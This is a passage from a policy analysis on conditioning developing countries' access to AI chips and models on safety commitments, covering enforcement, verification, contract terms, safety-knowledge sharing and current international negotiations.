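*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that relies more on trade than on gifts. An International AI Organization would check how well each government regulates AI and certify those that meet a minimum standard. Members would ban imports of goods made using an uncertified country's AI, and could also refuse to sell chips to that country. For example, if a Vietnamese carmaker used design software from an uncertified country, it could not sell its cars in member countries.

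Governments usually prefer to leave this kind of enforcement to others, because bans are costly. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that stopped applying the bans could lose its own access to members' markets. The organisation would certify countries instead of companies, so foreign inspectors would have less reason to enter a company's laboratories and see its secrets.

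In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) proposes binding rules only for loss of control over the most advanced systems and for their misuse in biological, cyber or military attacks. Governments would decide everything else for themselves. He models this on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the global system and left other banks to national regulators. He argues that most countries will reject even these narrow rules if they seem designed to keep latecomers out, so the rules have to come with access that is "real, funded, and early".

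In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe a public-private partnership that would distribute advanced AI to countries that lack it. They suggest, more speculatively, that such access could persuade governments to join a safety regime. The Oxford framework by Adan and colleagues goes further by making non-proliferation part of benefit-sharing.

### What a recipient would promise

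Most of these proposals would ask recipients for some combination of four promises.

| Promise | What the recipient has to do | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Make developers test powerful models for dangerous abilities, and employ regulators who understand the results | Read the law, question the regulators and review test reports |
| Security | Guard data centres and protect model weights from hackers | Count the chips and, with permission, try to break in |
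| No onward transfer | Refuse to pass chips, computing time or weights to banned users | Inspect chips and customer records, though copied weights leave little trace |
| No dangerous training runs | Stay below an agreed amount of training compute unless inspectors approve | Look for large data centres and examine their records |

Some countries can meet a given safety commitment more easily than others. Malawi could easily promise not to train a frontier model, but it might struggle to hire anyone who could enforce safety rules. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation they propose could monitor companies on behalf of governments that lack the staff.

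A limit on training could be the most burdensome promise for India, depending on where the limit is set. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed recent proposals and found that most set a threshold in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The thresholds for closer regulation ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Under one proposal, by Tolga Bilge, only a joint international laboratory could train a model above 10²³ FLOP.

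A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. Sarvam's larger model has about 105 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, so its training took at most about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token, as some recent designs do, the total was about 7.6 × 10²³. In either case, Bilge's rule would have prevented an Indian company from training it alone. Stauffacher's threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ would have allowed Sarvam to train a model that needed more than ten times as much computation.

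Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which developers could exceed a threshold only with rigorous oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models, would oversee audits of each model and of its developer's security and management. The network could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. For a country such as India, much would depend on whether its own institute had a say in those decisions.

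### What access is worth to the recipient

A government will accept safety conditions only if their burden is smaller than what it gains from access over its best alternative. The health ministry in the earlier invented example would lose 15 a year by moving to a well-prepared substitute and 30 by moving to an unprepared one, so it would accept conditions with a yearly burden of up to 15 in the first case and 30 in the second. A supplier can therefore ask for the most from countries that have done the least to prepare a substitute, and it can ask for less from every country as free models improve.

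Governments have already accepted conditions in exchange for chips. The UAE agreed to limit its cooperation with China, and CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States attach safeguards to Gulf data centres so that the UAE and Saudi Arabia do not overtake it in compute. These deals show that rich buyers will make promises about security and onward transfer to get scarce hardware. They are weaker evidence that a poor country would adopt costly safety rules to get cheaper chatbots.

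AI access may not yet be valuable enough to the poorest countries for them to make any serious commitment in return. A supplier that wants Malawi's cooperation might do better to offer electricity, internet connections and training along with the AI, as Stauffacher recommends.

CNAS also suggests offering useful AI applications abroad to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier compute. If this worked, hosted access would be more valuable to recipients, and a threat to withdraw it would be more serious. A government that cares about self-determination might see that as a reason to refuse the offer.

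### What suppliers can still withhold

O'Keefe's proposal depends mainly on chips. He writes that the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Together these countries could refuse chips to almost anyone, at least for a few years. Smuggling would weaken that threat, though. The Carnegie Endowment warned that largely removing controls on countries other than China would let large-scale smuggling continue.

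Models are much harder to withhold. American companies can refuse hosted access, but a ministry that dislikes their conditions can download a Chinese open-weight model without promising anything. In July 2024, six months before DeepSeek released R1, O'Keefe already expected competition from "more laissez-faire offers for technological aid from China". Chinese models have since become much stronger.

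Supporters of conditional access could reply that a free model still needs chips, so suppliers can attach conditions to the chips instead. This argument is convincing for training large models, because China is itself short of advanced chips, but less so for running small ones, which takes only a few chips.

The import bans that Trager and colleagues propose are another way to discourage a country from using unconditional Chinese AI, since it would still want to sell its goods to certified countries. But the threat is serious only if those countries buy a large share of its exports. A ban would also be very hard to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a shirt whether an uncertified model helped to design it.

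The most complete solution would be to include China. Stauffacher argues that rivals could agree on rules based on what a system can do, because they would apply equally to American, Chinese and open models. Rival nuclear exporters have agreed on similar common rules. But China would have to stop publishing the weights of models above some level of danger, and open models are one of its best ways to win users abroad. It might agree if it came to fear that terrorists or criminals would use those models against China.

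Without China, conditional access could still influence who trains very large models, but it could do little about who uses models that are already public.

### Checking that recipients comply

Inspectors can count chips, and Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a registry of every specialised AI chip, each with its own identity number. O'Keefe also mentions built-in mechanisms that might stop a buyer from using chips for certain purposes, but nobody yet knows how well these would resist a determined government.

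A limit on training compute becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take about 4.4 × 10²³ in three years. A treaty with a fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would then not cover it. Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but it would cover a growing number of ordinary projects, including many in developing countries.

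Tests of the models themselves give only partial assurance of safety. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in how testers word their questions can alter the results significantly. They also cite a 2024 statement by Britain's AI Security Institute that such tests could not certify a system as safe. So an inspector can confirm that India's regulator tested a model, but not that the model is harmless.

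A supplier that is less likely to detect cheating must threaten harsher penalties to deter it. Suppose that breaking a rule would gain a government 10 in a year, and that the penalty is losing a year's access, worth 15. If inspectors always catch cheating, the penalty exceeds the gain. If they catch it only half the time, the expected penalty is 7.5, which is less than the gain. Doubling the suspension to two years would raise the expected penalty to 15 and restore the deterrent, but an honest government would then lose more if it were falsely accused.

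### Changes in American policy

Recipients also have to believe that the supplier will provide the access it promised. In less than two years, American policy has gone from worldwide limits on compute to promoting exports, and then to the sudden suspension of Fable 5 and new licence requirements for chips.

Suppose Brazil had started tightening its laws in January 2025, hoping to get more chips under the Biden administration's limits. Four months later the Trump administration abandoned those limits, and the next year Brazil faced a new restriction for a different reason. A minister would now find it hard to argue that meeting another set of American conditions was worth a difficult vote in Brazil's Congress.

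Some of these changes helped recipients, and a government with an inconsistent chip policy might still keep a specific agreement. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen lists ways to make an American promise more believable, including a treaty that Congress ratifies and an international body that checks whether the United States delivers. The best evidence that it would keep its promise would be a record of keeping smaller ones, which takes years to build.

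He also suggests escrow, in which each side deposits something valuable with a neutral party and forfeits it by breaking the agreement. A deposit of $1 billion would hardly restrain a president who believed national security was at stake. Escrow might work better as insurance, because a recipient that suddenly lost access could use the money to switch suppliers.

Justen's most serious worry is that, in the longer term, very advanced AI might make a country so powerful that it could break almost any promise with few consequences. If other governments expect this, they may refuse agreements that would otherwise suit them, even if the leading country does not intend to cheat. He does not claim to have a solution.

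### Why revocable access encourages independence

A supplier can enforce safety conditions only if it can withdraw something it provides, but the more often it threatens to do so, the more reason recipients have to end their dependence on that supplier.

The health ministry's figures show how this could happen. Keeping a substitute ready was not worth the cost when the ministry put the chance of a permanent cut-off at 5% a year, but it would be if that estimate rose above about 10.5%. Conditions on access could easily raise it that far, especially if they are vague or the supplier alone decides whether the ministry has complied. If the ministry prepares a substitute in response, the supplier loses half of its long-term leverage.

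If sharing is irrevocable, a country that owns its chips and holds copies of the weights has little to fear from a cut-off, so it has less reason to invest in replacements. But it can also break its promises and keep the chips and weights. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed programme would let a country leave "with shared assets (e.g., compute and model weights)" and undermine the agreement. Anyone who obtained the weights, including a criminal group, could remove the safeguards.

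Dennis and colleagues find a similar trade-off between kinds of sharing. Giving countries the resources to build AI does the most for their self-determination but raises the risk that dangerous capabilities spread. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue from the recipients' side that "sharing" may recreate dependency, and call for access that neither the United States nor China controls.

A supplier can reduce the problem by letting recipients keep what they already have and attaching conditions only to future supplies. Kenya might keep its chips and an older model whatever happened, but would receive newer ones only if it complied with the agreement. Its clinics would then be safe from a sudden cut-off. The supplier's leverage would depend on how much better the newer technology was. The supplier would also have to limit permanent gifts to models it would be willing for anyone to have.

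### Terms that could ease the problem

Several contract terms could help, although each one reduces some risks and increases others.

**Phased transfer.** Justen suggests that both sides take small, reversible steps before making larger commitments. A country might get cloud credits in the first year, its own chips in the third and help with training models in the fifth. The supplier would lose less if the recipient cheated early, and the recipient could see whether the supplier delivered before giving up anything important. However, the recipient might never get the later instalments, which is a common complaint about promises of peaceful nuclear technology. The supplier, in turn, would have nothing left to withhold after the last instalment, so the agreement would work better if deliveries continued indefinitely, for example as regular replacements for old chips.

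A ministry that can switch from an American AI company to a French or Chinese one depends much less on any single government. But it can also escape safety conditions by switching, unless all the suppliers enforce the same ones. Suppliers that enforce the same conditions could also cut the ministry off together. An agreement could reduce that danger by requiring suppliers to share safety rules but decide everything else separately, so that a trade dispute with Washington would not end access to French models.

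**Notice periods.** A promise of six months' notice would let the unprepared health ministry move to another service while its old one was still running. Its loss in the first year would fall from 55 to about 30, because it would avoid most of the disruption. This is one of the least burdensome protections a supplier could offer. The main danger is that a recipient misusing a model could continue during the notice period. Suppliers would therefore insist on an exception for emergencies, but an exception broad enough to cover an unexplained order like the one against Fable 5 could make the promise worthless. A better clause might let the supplier block a particular user or function at once but require notice before cutting off a whole country.

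**Pooled compute under joint control.** Several countries could own a data centre together and require a vote before anyone lost access, which would protect members from a decision by one supplier. Inspectors could also watch a few large centres more easily than many small ones. Pooling would bring skilled people and chips together, which would help members learn but could also help one that secretly wanted to compete. The host country might keep the computing time for itself in a crisis, and concentration also creates a physical risk. Stauffacher reports that when attacks hit large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026, the outages spread to banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. Both risks are reasons to spread a pool over several countries.

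A country's rights could grow with its record of compliance. Passing inspections for three years, for example, could earn it more chips, longer notice periods or access to stronger models. Its government would then have more to lose by cheating. But this would also build up the capabilities of countries that could later decide they no longer need the agreement. A supplier that judges compliance itself can keep changing the standard, so independent certification of the kind Trager and colleagues propose would be fairer. Justen points out that countries expecting rewards for slowing down may first speed up to have more to bargain with. Basing rewards on inspections rather than on how threatening a country's AI programme looks would reduce that temptation.

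Giving recipients a voice in setting the rules makes them more likely to accept those rules, and makes it harder for a supplier to change them to win an unrelated dispute. Trager and colleagues propose an organisation whose board would include states with and without frontier AI, technical experts and civil society. Sharing control in this way would slow decisions and might weaken standards. Trager and colleagues also warn that states might use a monitoring organisation to obtain frontier laboratories' secrets. Recipients will be reassured only if their influence is real, but a veto over how American companies develop AI would be what Justen calls power-sharing, which the United States is much less likely to accept.

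Notice periods and a choice of suppliers mostly help recipients that fear coercion, while phased transfer and rights that grow with compliance mostly help suppliers that fear creating rivals. An agreement would probably need some of each. Small countries would have trouble negotiating such terms alone, so they have good reason to bargain as a group.

### Sharing knowledge about safety

Some help makes the supplier safer even if the recipient promises nothing in return. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that both sides clearly benefited from preventing an accident, and that the early devices were simple enough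 to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

More complex safety systems are harder to share. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that transferring them requires regular contact between engineers. Much of what the engineers know is tacit, so a manual is not enough. They also need to trust each other to keep the discussion away from secrets.

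Work between American and Chinese nuclear scientists shows that such contact takes a long time to build and that politics can easily interrupt it. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that scientific cooperation followed the political opening of the early 1970s, and cooperation on nuclear science, power and safety came soon after. China started late and was eager to learn. The two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016, but official contact has since broken down, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. NTI now helps to keep unofficial talks going, and experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

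Ding told Schmidt Sciences that China's safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power is remarkable and often among the best in the world. That does not prove that foreign engineers were responsible for it, since China also had its own strong reasons to avoid crashes and reactor accidents.

#### What AI testing institutes could share

Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities also depends on experience. A tester has to know how to get the best performance out of a model, which failures to ignore, and whether a good answer about biology would actually help someone build a weapon. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, divides what the British and American institutes know into three groups:

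1. They should share some things by default, such as testing standards, definitions of an AI incident, advice on running an institute, and software such as Britain's Inspect testing platform.
2. They should decide case by case on others, including detailed test methods and unfinished research.
3. They should normally withhold access to unreleased models, the results of tests before release, and companies' secrets.

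This is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but it conflicts with Ding's argument. A new institute most needs to learn the detailed methods, which are in the second group because a criminal could use them to draw dangerous abilities out of a model. An institute in Nairobi that received only the standards and software might be able to run a test but not know whether the result meant anything.

Joint tests of open-weight models could be a good compromise. British and Kenyan testers could examine a Chinese model together without exposing any company's secrets, because the weights are already public. They could begin with less dangerous subjects, such as wrong medical advice in Swahili, and move on to cyberattacks once they knew each other better. Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, so the formal connection already exists. Testers would probably learn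 more from year-long staff exchanges than from annual conferences.

Institutes have to be more careful with a rival, because safety research can also make AI more capable. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made them both safer and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that shared protocols and methods for verifying agreements are probably among the best subjects for rivals to work on together. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends risk management and incident reporting over technical help, and suggests that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later. These worries apply much less to Kenya, which is more likely to lack the time or money to use what it receives.

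Withholding basic safety knowledge to punish a country for breaking an agreement would usually be a mistake, because everyone is at greater risk if its developers stop learning how to test their models. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* discusses treating safety as a good that all countries can use without leaving less for others. It adds that shared responsibility must not make leading developers and states less accountable. Even if Britain trained every safety tester in Africa, for example, OpenAI would still be responsible for its own models.

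### Where international talks stand

Developing countries have asked mainly for access, skills and a say in decisions. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, which China proposed and more than 140 countries co-sponsored. It encouraged rich countries to help but did not require them to.

India's summit in February 2026 was the first of the AI safety summits to be held in a developing country. Before it, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) listed requests from a workshop of experts from rich and poor countries. The experts wanted the summit's declaration to commit governments to open-weight models, more representative data and responsible licences. They also asked India to lead a shared public infrastructure that would offer compute credits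 and models in many languages. Other requests included patent pools like those for medicines, and a review of AI's benefits and harms in developing countries.

The experts wanted safeguards against misuse, but they did not offer restraint in exchange for access. The declaration that governments endorsed at the summit was voluntary, so it gave no country a right to chips or models. The American delegation also rejected global governance of AI at the summit, so governments were unlikely to negotiate a binding exchange there.

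The UN may be a better place for poor countries to negotiate, because every state is a member. Its advisory body on AI counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that belonged to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to advise it. Meetings of the dialogue are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Stauffacher wants governments to use the dialogue to negotiate safety duties and access together, and he wants the panel to review the compute threshold. But the dialogue is a forum for discussion, so governments would still have to agree on a treaty and pay for what they promised.

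The G20, a group of large economies, is smaller and includes the main suppliers. Under the American presidency in September 2026, its members agreed on principles for emerging technologies that aimed to speed up innovation, investment and growth (IANS, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*, 2026). Britain takes over the presidency in December, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has already offered the country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

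On November 30 Burnham set out plans for a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for humans to be able to intervene in AI systems, developers to report incidents, and independent safety checks. Burnham's office also lists beneficial use among the compact's aims. Burnham explained the urgency by warning that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

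Britain will have to overcome American reservations and accommodate Chinese ambitions, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises a Politico analysis. It will also ask other countries to accept safeguards before it has passed its own dedicated AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the government intends to seek international agreement first.

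The compact's announced principles do not promise anyone chips, models or money. India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa belong to the G20 and could ask for these things in return for their support. Most poorer African states would have to rely on the African Union, which has a single seat. So far, governments have mostly discussed access in Delhi and at the launch of WAICO in Shanghai, and safety in London. A conditional agreement would require them to negotiate both together.
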